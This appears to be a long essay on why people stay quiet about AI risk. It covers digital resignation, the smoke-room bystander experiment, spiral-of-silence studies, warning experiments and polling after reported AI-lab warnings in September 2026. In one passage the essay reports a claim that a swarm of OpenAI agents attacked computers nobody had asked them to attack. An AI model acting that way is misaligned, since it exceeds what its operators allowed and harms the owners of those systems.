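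People who knew more about how marketers use personal data were more likely to accept a supermarket discount in exchange for their own data, so ignorance doesn't explain why they gave it up. Draper and Turow later called the feeling that nothing can be done "digital resignation", and argued that companies encourage it by making privacy policies hard to read and settings hard to find. Eszter Hargittai and Alice Marwick found a similar feeling in focus groups with 40 young adults, who understood the risks but thought some loss of privacy was unavoidable.

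People who feel resigned can still act when acting becomes easy. In 2021 Apple began to require iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. By most estimates, more than half of the people asked refused. They didn't have to become more worried about privacy first, because a working button let them act on the worry they already had.

People similarly dislike what AI companies are doing, expect it to continue and keep using the products. But while people can protect themselves from tracking by refusing it, they cannot opt out of AI's effects on the labour market, because someone who never uses a chatbot can still lose a job to one.

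### When people really are powerless

In 1957 the economist Anthony Downs argued that it can be rational for voters to remain ignorant about politics, because studying takes time and one vote almost never decides an election. If $p$ is the chance of casting the deciding vote, $q$ the amount by which studying raises the chance of picking the better candidate, and $B$ the benefit if that candidate wins, then studying is worth roughly

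$$p \times q \times B.$$

Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin estimated that the average American voter had a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election. Suppose the better candidate's AI policy is worth $1,000 to each of 340 million Americans, and a few evenings of reading raise a voter's chance of picking that candidate by five percentage points. If she considers only her own $1,000, the reading is worth less than a ten-thousandth of a cent to her. If she cares about everyone else's $1,000 as much as her own, it is worth about $280, and if she cares a tenth as much, about $28. So whether it is rational for her to ignore AI policy depends largely on how much she cares about strangers.

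People can be ignorant in this way without being afraid or in denial. They would skip a long article about AI regulation but wouldn't mind hearing the main points from a friend, whereas someone avoiding the topic would want to change the subject. Researchers can't distinguish the two with surveys that only measure how much people know.

Some people underestimate their influence. In a study published in 2015, Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole randomly chose which Michigan legislators would get phone calls from constituents about an anti-bullying bill. They found that the calls raised a legislator's chance of supporting it by about 12 percentage points. People who think it is pointless for a group of neighbours to call about a bill like that are probably wrong. Calls about AI would have less effect if well-funded companies were lobbying on the other side, and no state legislature can control what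 a laboratory in another country builds.

Even someone who is right to feel powerless over the development of AI can still make choices about their own life. A graphic design student, for example, could gain far more from finding out whether clients are likely to pay for logos when she graduates than from working out how Congress should regulate AI.

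## Experiments and field studies on staying silent

A person can worry about AI, believe something can be done and still say nothing because of what others might think. In experiments on other subjects, mostly climate change, people were less willing to speak when they expected disagreement, though the effect was usually small. In fieldwork in a Norwegian town and an American suburb, people avoided talking about subjects they knew were serious. Hardly anyone has done this kind of research on AI, so the claim that social pressure keeps people quiet about it rests mainly on analogy.

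### Smoke in the waiting room

In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published an experiment in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room through a vent. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time. Others sat with two people secretly working for the researchers, and these two glanced at the smoke, shrugged and went on writing. Weird Universe's *The Smoke-Filled Room* quotes the original report as saying that "only one of the ten subjects" in this group reported the smoke. The other nine stayed for the full six minutes. With so few students, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 45%, which is still far below 75%.

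Another version put three ordinary students in the room together. If each had behaved as he would have alone, the chance that at least one reported the smoke would have been $1 - 0.25^3 \approx 98\%$. Somebody reported it in only three of eight groups.

When Latané and Darley interviewed the students who had kept quiet, most said they had decided there was no fire. They had taken the smoke for steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two suspected a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. So their calm companions seem to have changed what they believed, as well as what they dared to do. But people sometimes invent such reasons afterwards to excuse themselves.

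FORRT's *Bystander Effect*, a teaching resource, describes two explanations that Latané and Darley gave for inaction in groups. People may assume that someone else will act, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility, or the presence of others may make them hesitate when they are unsure. Diffusion of responsibility does not explain the smoke experiment well, because each student was in danger himself. It may better explain silence about AI, since someone worried about AI can easily assume that researchers and regulators are dealing with it.

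### A fire alarm for AI

*There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, applied the experiment to AI. He argued that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under a door, but once it rings, everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, and "you know you won't lose face" by leaving (reprinted in Isegoria's *What's a fire alarm for?*). He expected no such signal for AI. Even experts can think an invention is decades away when it is nearly here. Wilbur Wright, by his own account, said in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, and he flew two years later.

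Yudkowsky thought the students suspected a fire but were afraid of looking silly, whereas the students themselves said they had stopped believing there was a fire. If calm neighbours also persuaded people that AI poses no danger, people should tell pollsters that they are calm, and they don't. Fear of embarrassment fits the polls better, but the experiment gives less evidence for it. Other people's calm may instead make the worry seem less urgent without removing it, which would explain why so many Americans say AI concerns them but so few name it as a leading problem.

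The heads of the leading AI laboratories now warn the public themselves, which is closer to a fire alarm than Yudkowsky expected anyone to get. A worried accountant can quote the chief executive of Anthropic to her colleagues without sounding eccentric. But she can't tell whether they have read the same interview, whereas everyone in a building hears a fire alarm at once. People who hear a fire alarm also know to leave, and there is no equivalent response to a warning about AI. The laboratory heads have also gone on building the technology, which might reasonably make others wonder how worried they are.

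A University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers found that the threat to human existence was not their main worry (Karanam, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, late 2025). *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) found little strong evidence that prominent warnings had made the public more interested in regulating AI.

In a 2017 MetaFilter discussion of *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, a commenter called zabuni objected that the alarm had been ringing for decades, and that AI had been ten years away for longer than zabuni had been alive. The point was fair at the time. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, had predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. People who have seen such predictions fail have some reason not to act on new ones, although recent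 forecasts have more often underestimated the speed of AI progress than overestimated it.

### What students were afraid of

Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when most people hold a view but wrongly think that most others don't. This can contribute to a "spiral of silence", which the German pollster Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann described in the 1970s. People who think their view is in the minority stop voicing it, which makes it seem even rarer and silences more of them.

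In *Climate of silence*, Geiger and Swim (2016) tested both ideas on students at Pennsylvania State University. In a pilot survey, far more students were concerned about climate change than doubted it, yet only 30% of another group realised that most students were concerned. The researchers then asked 305 students who did not doubt climate change to imagine working on a class project in the library. In the scenario, the group gets distracted, somebody mentions the weather, and the student thinks of bringing up climate change. The students rated how likely they would be to discuss it, from −2 (very unlikely) to 2 (very likely).

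Students who thought most of their fellow students were doubtful averaged −0.85. Those who correctly thought most were concerned averaged −0.23, so even they were slightly more likely to keep quiet than to talk. A campaign to correct the misperception might narrow this gap, but it would not by itself get the average student to bring up the climate over coursework. Only the opinion of people like those at the table seemed to matter, since what students thought about the American public as a whole made no difference to their answers.

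Geiger and Swim also asked students how they would come across if they brought up climate change. Students who thought others were doubtful about it expected to seem less competent, but not significantly less likeable, and they were no more afraid of being called alarmist or a complainer. The researchers conclude that people keep quiet about climate change because they fear losing respect. That conclusion is too strong, because expected competence accounted for only about a seventh of the gap in willingness to talk. Most of the gap must come from something they did not measure.

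In a second experiment, 194 students came to a classroom in groups and gave their opinions on climate change with electronic clickers. The researchers then showed a fake graph of the class's answers, showing either a concerned or an unconcerned majority, and told the students they were about to discuss the subject in small groups. Concerned students were more willing to take part if the graph showed a concerned majority. Doubters were less willing if it did, by about the same amount.

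This is better evidence that perceived opinion causes silence, because the graph each class saw was chosen at random. But everyone in a session saw the same graph, and with 11 to 24 people in each, there can't have been more than 17 sessions. Geiger and Swim seem to have analysed the students as if each had been assigned a graph individually, which makes the result look more certain than it is. Telling students that concern was rising or falling had no effect, though spiral of silence theory predicts one.

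If the same applies to AI, Matt Shumer's fear of sounding as if he had lost his mind is probably typical. A nurse who has read that AI might soon do most office work may keep quiet because she expects someone to ask how that would work and wouldn't know the answer, rather than because she expects her friends to dislike her for saying so. The clicker experiment also suggests that AI enthusiasts will keep quiet when they think most people in the room are worried, so silence doesn't always hide concern.

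### Guessing what the country thinks

Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022), in *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support*, measured how wrong people are about national opinion. In spring 2021 they asked a representative sample of 6,119 adults what percentage of Americans worried about climate change and what percentage supported each of four policies. They compared the guesses with polls from the same year that used the same policy descriptions.

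| Opinion | Actual share | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| At least somewhat worried about climate change | 66% | 43% |
| A carbon tax that pays for cuts in other taxes | 67% | 37% |
| Wind and solar power on public land | 80% | 43% |
| All electricity from renewable sources by 2035 | 66% | 40% |
| A Green New Deal | 66% | 38% |

On every question, about eight or nine people in ten guessed too low. Republicans were further off than Democrats, but people in every state and demographic group underestimated support. People with a doctorate were 27 points too low on average, barely less than the 28 points for people who had not finished high school. People were no better at judging opinion in their own state than in the country as a whole.

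The guesses may be less wrong than they look, because agreeing with a policy in a survey has no consequences for the respondent. Washington State, which usually votes Democratic, held a referendum in 2016 on a carbon tax that would have paid for cuts in other taxes, and about 41% voted for it. A carbon fee on the ballot two years later got about 43%. Opponents spent heavily against the fee, and the details of both proposals put some supporters off. Still, a guess that 37% of Americans support a carbon tax was closer to those results than the polls were. Sparkman and colleagues argue that flattering wording in a poll should raise people's guesses as much as it raises support. That seems doubtful, because someone can be persuaded by a description and still suspect that their neighbours wouldn't be.

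Part of the error may come from the way people estimate any percentage they don't know. Suppose they start from a default guess $m$ and move only part of the way towards the true share $p$:

$$\text{guess} = w\,p + (1-w)\,m.$$

If $m = 25\%$ and $w = 0.3$, people will estimate support for a policy at about 38% when it is really 67%, and will guess that about 18% of people do something that only 2% do. *Rethinking pluralistic ignorance* found the same pattern in five experiments with 5,081 people, who underestimated broad support for climate action but overestimated how many people donate money or take part in politics for it. A default of 50% can't explain the results in the table, though, because average guesses for a majority view would then never fall below half. People must also have had some reason to start low. Sparkman and colleagues suggest that people's perception of public opinion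 may lag years behind actual opinion.

Telling people the true figures has had little effect. *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* (Geiger, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 3,653 people in 11 countries. (This is Sandra Geiger, not Nathaniel Geiger, who ran the student experiments.) People underestimated how many of their compatriots accept that humans cause climate change, by between 7.5 percentage points in Indonesia and 20.8 in Brazil. Giving them the real figure barely made them more willing to speak; the effect was about 0.05 and could easily have been zero. In *Rethinking pluralistic ignorance*, correcting people's estimates had some effect on how willing they said they were to donate, but none on what they gave.

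The clicker experiment may have worked better because its graph was invented, so it could show more agreement than a real class would have. The graph also described the people the students were about to talk to, whereas the figure in Vienna's study was for a whole country. The library scenario had already suggested that national opinion makes little difference to a conversation among five people.

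### How strong is the spiral?

Noelle-Neumann tested willingness to speak by asking people to imagine a long train journey with a stranger who brings up a controversial subject. *The “Spiral of Silence” Revisited* (2018) combined 66 later studies in this tradition, with more than 27,000 participants, and found a correlation of 0.10 between thinking that others agree and being willing to speak. If half of people speak up on a subject, and half think that others agree with them, this correlation means that about 55% of those who feel supported speak up, compared with 45% of the rest.

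The correlation was much higher, at 0.34, when people talked to family, friends or neighbours about "obtrusive" issues, meaning those they experience directly. On the same assumptions, 67% of those who feel supported would speak, compared with 33% of the others. This is evidence against the idea that people save their honest opinions for those closest to them. AI is an obtrusive issue for an illustrator whose clients have switched to image generators, and she may find it harder to discuss at a family dinner than online. Most people don't directly experience the loss of human control over AI, so the lower correlation is probably the better guide for that issue.

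These are correlations, and talking can also change what people think others believe, because people who never mention a subject don't find out who agrees with them. Fewer studies have tested whether silence grows over time, as the spiral theory claims. Matthes, in *Observing the „spiral“ in the spiral of silence*, questioned the same people three times about unemployment and found support for this claim. It is less certain why people stay silent. Noelle-Neumann thought that they fear isolation, but Juncosa Calahorrano (2025), in *Uncovering the Spiral of Silence in online political deliberation*, found no significant link between that fear and willingness to speak. That fits the Pennsylvania result, in which students worried more about looking ignorant than about being disliked.

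### The missing survey on AI

There seems to be no published study that asks people how many others worry about AI. The closest is probably *Mapping and Increasing Americans’ Actual and Perceived Support for Initiatives Protecting Future Generations* (Fiore Law, Gittle and colleagues, 2025). Its eight studies, with 6,464 people, found broad support in both parties for giving future generations political representation, but Americans vastly underestimated that support. Officials may make the same mistake. *Americans and policymakers underestimate endorsement for the most popular climate solution narrative* reports that 500 local policymakers, like the public, greatly underestimated how many people want both personal and political action on climate change. If congressional staff underestimate worry about AI as badly, that could help explain why so few of them expected AI to matter in November.

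A study on AI could start by asking people to guess figures that polls have already measured, such as how many out of 100 American adults are more concerned than excited about AI (about 52) and how many are at least somewhat concerned that it could threaten human survival (about 73). Outside the United States, researchers could use *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which found strong support for regulating AI in all seven countries it covered. They should ask the same questions about the respondent's friends and colleagues, and ask how competent, likeable or alarmist someone would seem if they brought up the subject at lunch. They should also include something rare, such as joining a protest against AI, to see whether people misjudge all percentages.

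Researchers could ask participants to guess how many people are worried about AI, tell a random half the true figures, and ask everyone a month later whom they had talked to about AI. If people stay quiet because they underestimate how many others are worried, those who had guessed too low should talk more after learning the truth. If people already know that most others are worried, pluralistic ignorance can't be what keeps them quiet.

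People in the AI industry would make a good second sample, since they may misjudge the public too. According to EMARKETER's *Experts miscalculate consumers’ AI trust and use*, 79% of AI specialists thought people use AI several times a day, while 27% of the public said they did. The specialists may have been closer to the truth, because many people use AI without recognising it. But they could still be wrong when they say nobody outside their field is worried.

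### The price of a false alarm

Warning the public is riskier than bringing up AI in conversation, because a warning can publicly turn out to be wrong. *Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) reports ten experiments with 5,342 people, who were reluctant to warn about large but unlikely risks. They expected that if the disaster didn't happen, others would call them alarmist and blame them for wasting society's resources. The pattern appeared for natural, technological and financial risks, in both the United States and China. Many participants were willing to give up a quarter of a month's salary to warn anonymously instead of publicly. Elected local officials in the United States, who took part in one of the experiments, were also reluctant to warn.

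A little arithmetic shows why unlikely disasters are the hardest to warn about. Suppose an engineer thinks a dam has a probability $p$ of failing this year. If she warns and it fails, she gains credit $C$, and if she warns and it holds, she suffers blame $B$. Looking only at her reputation, she should warn if $pC > (1-p)B$, or

$$p > \frac{B}{B+C}.$$

If the blame for a false alarm and the credit for a correct warning are equally large, warning is in her interest only if she thinks the dam will probably fail. But if an inspection costs $1 million and would prevent $100 million of damage, the town benefits from a warning whenever the chance of failure is above 1%. Between 1% and 50%, she does better by staying silent, even though this is bad for the town. A forecaster who gives AI a 5% chance of ending humanity has even less incentive to warn people, since nobody would be left to give credit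 for being right.

In most of these studies, participants imagined a situation and said what they would do and what they expected others to think. People who give real warnings also gain attention, and some gain money. Fear of blame also doesn't seem to have silenced Dario Amodei, who said that AI agents could be able to take over the internet within a year. If they can't do so by September 2027, his critics can call him wrong, even though he said only that they "could". People with less standing may decide whether to speak up based on how the critics treat him.

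A post on the blog worldspiritsockpuppet argues that people should score a person's or movement's whole record of warnings instead of denouncing every warning that doesn't come true. If someone gives twenty different dangers a 5% chance each, about one of them should happen. Scoring works for forecasts about jobs or hacking, where there are many results to check, but hardly at all for a single forecast of extinction.

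Weather research suggests that adding a probability to warnings is a simpler remedy. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) describes work on snow and ice warnings by Jared LeClerc and a colleague, who found that people trusted and followed warnings more when they included a probability. A forecast of a 30% chance of ice can be correct even if the roads stay dry. People can learn what 30% means from daily weather forecasts, but they can't do this with AI. Giving a number might still protect the person who warns about AI, because they will have said in advance that the disaster may well not happen.

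### A warm winter in Norway

Most of the experiments ask people what they would say, but the sociologist Kari Norgaard studied what people actually said for her book *Living in Denial* (2011). She spent the unusually warm winter of 2000–2001 in a rural town in western Norway, which she called Bygdaby to protect its residents. The first snow came about two months late. The ski area had to make artificial snow, and the ice on the lake was too thin for fishing. Local and national newspapers linked the weather to global warming.

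People in Bygdaby knew about climate change, and many told Norgaard in interviews that it troubled them, but she heard little about it in ordinary life. Somebody would remark on the strange weather, others would agree, and the conversation would move on. Residents did not write to the newspaper about climate change or press their politicians on it. Norgaard concluded that residents collectively kept the subject at a distance by following unspoken rules about what was suitable to talk about and how people ought to feel. Teachers, for instance, thought they should stay hopeful in front of their pupils. She thought the subject brought up fear and helplessness, and also guilt, because Norway is rich from oil.

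If she was right, more information would have made little difference, because people already had it. A student in the Pennsylvania classroom who wrongly thinks that others are unconcerned might speak up after seeing the real figures. But the people of Bygdaby would learn nothing from a poll, because on her account they all know that the others are uneasy and stay silent to spare one another an unpleasant evening.

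George Marshall, of the British group Climate Outreach, treats such silence as a cause of inaction and calls breaking it a key to progress on climate change (*Naming, challenging and breaking the climate silence*, 2016). But people may also talk little because nothing is happening that they could join or vote for. Silence would then be a result of inaction, and would end by itself once there was something to discuss.

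### "Close to home"

Nina Eliasoph's *Avoiding Politics* (1998) is based on more than two years among volunteers, activists and members of a country-and-western dance club in an American suburb. She listened to the same people in different settings and found that they talked about narrower concerns as their audience grew. In private, they spoke about justice, the environment and the state of the country, but at a meeting or in front of a reporter, they said they were concerned only about their own children or street. Volunteers told her that they cared about what was "close to home", yet they avoided large problems such as pollution even when the source was nearby. She thought they did this partly to keep up their faith that ordinary people can make a difference, since discussing problems that nobody in the room could fix would have discouraged everyone.

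Her findings suggest another way to read the protests against AI data centres. A woman who tells the county board about noise and electricity bills may have talked to her sister the night before about what AI will do to her children's chances in life, and left that out because it would sound grand or naive at a public meeting and because the board can't do anything about it. If so, the record of the meeting understates how much people in the town care about AI itself. She could equally care only about the noise. A pollster or a reporter at the meeting could not tell which was true without also knowing how she talks in private, as an observer who knew her in both settings would.

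### Listening to people talk about AI

Existing interviews and focus groups on AI show what people say when asked. The polling firm Ipsos MORI held public discussions about machine learning for the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, which published the results in 2017. Participants judged each use of the technology separately, and worried that it could harm or replace them, make services impersonal and narrow their choices. In its June 2025 survey of 5,023 adults, Pew Research Center let people describe the risks of AI to society in their own words.

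This research can't show whether people avoid the subject, because the researcher has already raised it and made it acceptable to discuss. Someone who talks about AI for an hour in a focus group may not have mentioned it to anyone in the previous year. To observe avoidance, a researcher would have to spend months somewhere that AI is changing, such as an accountancy firm or a translation agency, and note when the subject comes up, who changes it and what people say about it later in private. No published study of AI seems to have done this with silence as its main question.

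Observation can catch things that people wouldn't report in a survey, such as a joke that ends a conversation, or a remark someone makes in the car park after saying nothing in the meeting. It is much less able to show why people stay silent. Geiger and Swim note that people who don't discuss climate change may be choosing to keep quiet or may not be interested. An observer watching from a distance can't tell which. Norgaard and Eliasoph had private interviews and conversations to help them tell the difference, but they still had to interpret what they heard, and another observer might have taken the same pauses for ordinary politeness.

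Researchers also risk finding denial everywhere if they treat talking about AI as a sign of concern and silence as a sign of suppressed concern. One safeguard is to count how often people mention other serious subjects that don't affect them that day, such as a distant war or the national debt. If colleagues at the accountancy firm never discuss those either, their silence about AI needs no special explanation.

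## What happens when people are warned

If people are quiet about AI because they don't know what is coming, telling them should change what they think and do. In experiments, warnings about AI have made people more concerned about the danger described, at least for the next few minutes, but hardly any researchers have checked what those people did afterwards. The warnings of September 2026 reached far more people than any experiment could. Yet answers barely changed on two questions that pollsters asked in the same words before and after those warnings.

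### Headlines about extinction

In May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Critics said such talk drew attention away from harms AI was already causing, such as discrimination and misinformation. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this claim in three experiments, published in 2025, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a possible catastrophe, as a source of present harms or as a benefit, and then said how concerned they were about various risks.

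The catastrophe headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms, which worried them much more. The experiments had so many participants that they should have detected even a fairly small drop in concern about present harms, so the critics were probably wrong about what worries ordinary readers.

They may still be right about attention. Participants rated each risk separately, so they could rate one highly without rating another lower. An editor with one front page, or a senator with one free afternoon for AI, has to choose among risks, and an experiment on readers can't show which ones they would drop.

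### Warnings about jobs

Telling people that AI will take jobs soon has had less effect. In the experiment described earlier, Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave about 2,400 Americans different dates for when AI would threaten jobs. The date made little difference to their worry or to their support for policies such as retraining and a basic income.

Participants may not have believed the date. But in three earlier experiments, which Zhang reported in 2019, American workers who read about automation became more convinced that it threatened American jobs, and their views on welfare, trade and immigration still didn't change. So people can accept a warning about jobs without wanting the government to do anything different, perhaps because the warning didn't tell them which policy would help.

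A full argument can change people's views more than a date or a statistic can. Alexander Coppock, Emily Ekins and David Kirby randomly assigned people to read one of five newspaper opinion pieces. They reported in 2018 that readers moved about half a point towards the writer's view on a seven-point scale, and that the change lasted at least a month. None of the pieces was about AI, and each argued for a particular policy, which many AI warnings don't do.

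Few studies have tested the effect of articles and videos about AI risk, and those that exist are weak. In 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch campaign group, showed articles and videos to American and Dutch participants. More of them listed AI among the likely causes of human extinction afterwards than before. This is unsurprising, because someone who has just watched a video about AI causing extinction will think of AI when asked what might cause it. The randomised trial of three videos mentioned earlier should be more informative when its results appear.

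### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He made his case for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the audience's views before and after the event.

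About 180 people came, and the researchers could match both sets of answers for 89 of them. The main question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, if companies carried on largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges, such as 40–60%.

The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which sounds like a jump of 20 points. The average, worked out from the middle of each range, rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. The average describes the change better, because 61% of people gave the same answer twice and a few people crossing from one range into the next can shift the median. The size of the change depended on how much people had already heard about the subject:

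| Prior familiarity | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The study had no control group, but this matters less than usual because little else can have happened to the audience in an hour. If people had only been wavering, about as many would have lowered their answers as raised them. Instead, 29 raised theirs and 6 lowered theirs, so the event almost certainly caused the rise. Some of the 29 may not have changed their minds, though, because people who have just spent an hour with a speaker may feel they should answer as he would, even anonymously. Soares also co-wrote the study of his own talk, and nobody asked the audience again a month later.

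The audience was also unusual. Before Soares spoke, their median answer was 50%, compared with the 5% that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. About 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. The event raised this only to 96%, though the share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%.

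Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates of the risk the most, as we would expect if ignorance is the obstacle. But they had arrived with much the same estimates as people who knew the arguments well, so unfamiliarity with the arguments had not led this audience to think the risk was small. That may be because people who thought it was small did not attend.

### Sixteen days in September

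On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI, and wrote that the two companies were racing towards AI that improves itself. Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, though that figure probably counts views rather than readers.

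The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI share human aims, publicly agreed with him. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Hubinger wrote, and put the chance at more than 10% within a decade. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) also quotes Hubinger admitting that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for superintelligence.

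Their chief executive followed on Saturday with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build the next AI, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack. He did not want to stop training models, but he wanted outside evaluators to work inside every leading company, companies in democracies to agree on limits, and governments to seek a global agreement. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman said the same day that they shared his concerns.

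President Trump dismissed the warnings, blaming unnamed "negative forces" and saying he wanted to keep America's lead over China, according to MPR News' *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). David Sacks, a Trump adviser, told the companies to slow down if their models scared them and to stop pretending they needed permission. Republican House Speaker Mike Johnson wanted some safety measures but said "we don't need everybody to panic right now", according to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026).

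On 23 September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, both on the left, unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence. Fortune's *It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down'* (2026) reports that the ban would cover any system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. The bill would also halt work on the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules, and some violations could be punished by up to 20 years in prison. Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, which had little chance of passing in a Republican-controlled Congress.

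### The same questions, before and after

The Quinnipiac University Poll asked in March and late September whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's day-to-day lives. The share expecting more harm went from 55% to 53%. If each poll has a margin of error of about 3 points, the true change was probably between a fall of six points and a rise of two, so a large rise is unlikely.

However, the question is a poor test of these warnings. A retired teacher could believe everything in Hubinger's post and still say that AI does more good than harm in her day-to-day life, because it helps her with her Spanish.

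Reuters and Ipsos asked a broader question, whether AI is having a positive or negative impact on society. *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reports that 39% said negative in their poll of 17 to 20 September, up from 36% in August and the highest share since they began asking in March. Only 11% said positive.

That headline makes more of the result than it deserves. The poll questioned 1,277 adults and has a margin of error of 3 points, so if the August poll was of similar size, a difference of 3 points or more would turn up about one time in six even if opinion hadn't changed at all. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a real 3-point rise from 36%, a pollster needs roughly 4,000 people in each poll:

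$$n \approx \frac{2\,p(1-p)\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{d^2} = \frac{2 \times 0.36 \times 0.64 \times 7.84}{0.03^2} \approx 4{,}000.$$

A small effect could therefore go undetected. In the Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed the news about AI companies calling for slower development. If that news had persuaded one in 25 of them to change their answer to "negative", the national figure would have risen by just under 3 points. The actual rise was about that size, which is also about as much as chance can produce.

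YouGov found larger changes, but over a longer time. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares 2023 with 2026:

| Question | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll: AI will do more harm than good in day-to-day life | 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) | −2 |
| Reuters/Ipsos: AI is having a negative impact on society | 36% (August 2026) | 39% (September 2026) | +3 |
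| YouGov, liberals: concerned about AI ending humanity | 42% (2023) | 61% (2026) | +19 |
| YouGov, conservatives: concerned about AI ending humanity | 45% (2023) | 44% (2026) | −1 |

The 19-point change among liberals could have built up at any time in three years, so it is weak evidence about September. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a poll taken closer to that time, on 18 to 21 September. If concern was rising quickly on YouGov's questions while it stayed flat on Quinnipiac's, the most likely reason is that the questions measure different things. YouGov asked how serious the risks of AI are, and people can think a risk is serious without expecting it to make their daily lives worse.

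In November 1983 about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on the Midwest. The political scientist William Adams and his colleagues polled people just before and after the broadcast and found almost no change in their views on nuclear weapons. Most viewers already believed that a nuclear war would be dreadful. Half of Americans were likewise already mainly concerned about AI before September, so the AI warnings had fewer people to persuade.

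### Two-thirds see a risk of extinction

Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reports on a POLITICO poll. Sputnik's *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), from the Russian state news agency, gives a breakdown that adds up to the same 63%. In the online poll, held between 13 and 15 September, 17% thought it almost certain that AI would destroy humanity and 46% saw a large or moderate risk. Another 15% saw a small risk, 7% saw none and the rest didn't know.

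POLITICO's pollster, Public First, began interviewing the day after Amodei published his essay and five days after Coxon resigned, when the story was being widely covered. The poll seems to have no earlier baseline, so the 63% may be far higher than it would have been in August, or much the same.

Older surveys don't show whether opinion has changed, because they asked different questions. The median American in Coleman and colleagues' 2022 survey put the chance of human extinction within 100 years, from any cause, at 5%. Someone who holds that view might well call the risk from AI "moderate", since a 5% chance of everyone dying is not small. If many people use the word that way, POLITICO's result is compatible with opinion having hardly changed since 2022. The 17% who said they were almost certain are harder to take at face value, because their estimate is far above Hubinger's "more than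 10%" and careless answers to online polls inflate extreme views the most.

Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reports that only 26% of poll respondents thought AI leaders' talk about the end of humanity was a marketing stunt. Two weeks later, about three-quarters of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no trust in those leaders. Many Americans apparently believe a warning from people they don't trust, which is reasonable if they think the leaders have little to gain from frightening customers.

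Answers also changed a good deal when a question mentioned that safety might mean falling behind other countries. In the Ipsos poll, 73% said it was more important to develop AI safely than to keep a lead over other countries, and 23% said the lead mattered more. In the same week, POLITICO asked whether it would be acceptable for the United States to fall behind other countries to make AI safer. Only 43% said yes, while 37% would accept the risk to stay ahead. The margin in favor of safety was 50 points in the Ipsos poll and 6 in POLITICO's. President Trump's argument about China therefore has more public support than the Ipsos result suggests.

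### Who changed their minds

The clearest long-term change is among liberals, who were slightly less concerned than conservatives about AI ending humanity in 2023 and are now 17 points more concerned. In YouGov's poll of 18 to 21 September, 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans.

The gap looks smaller in the POLITICO poll, where 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. The two groups were equally likely to call that outcome almost certain. They differed more on what to do. Among Harris voters, 58% wanted a pause and 28% wanted to carry on because of the benefits. Among Trump voters, 44% wanted a pause and 40% wanted to carry on.

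The timing of the polls doesn't fit well with the idea that President Trump talked Republicans out of worrying. Democrats were already more concerned than Republicans in Pew's June survey, three months before his remarks in Ireland on 13 September. In a POLITICO poll taken over the three days starting with those remarks, most of his voters said the danger was real. He may have kept Republican concern from rising as much as it otherwise would have, but only a poll that questioned the same Republicans before and after the remarks could show that.

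There seem to be no comparable figures by age from before and after the warnings. Young adults had already been growing more worried for three years, so if a poll showed them more worried in October than in June, some of that rise would probably have happened without the warnings.

### Priorities, action and November

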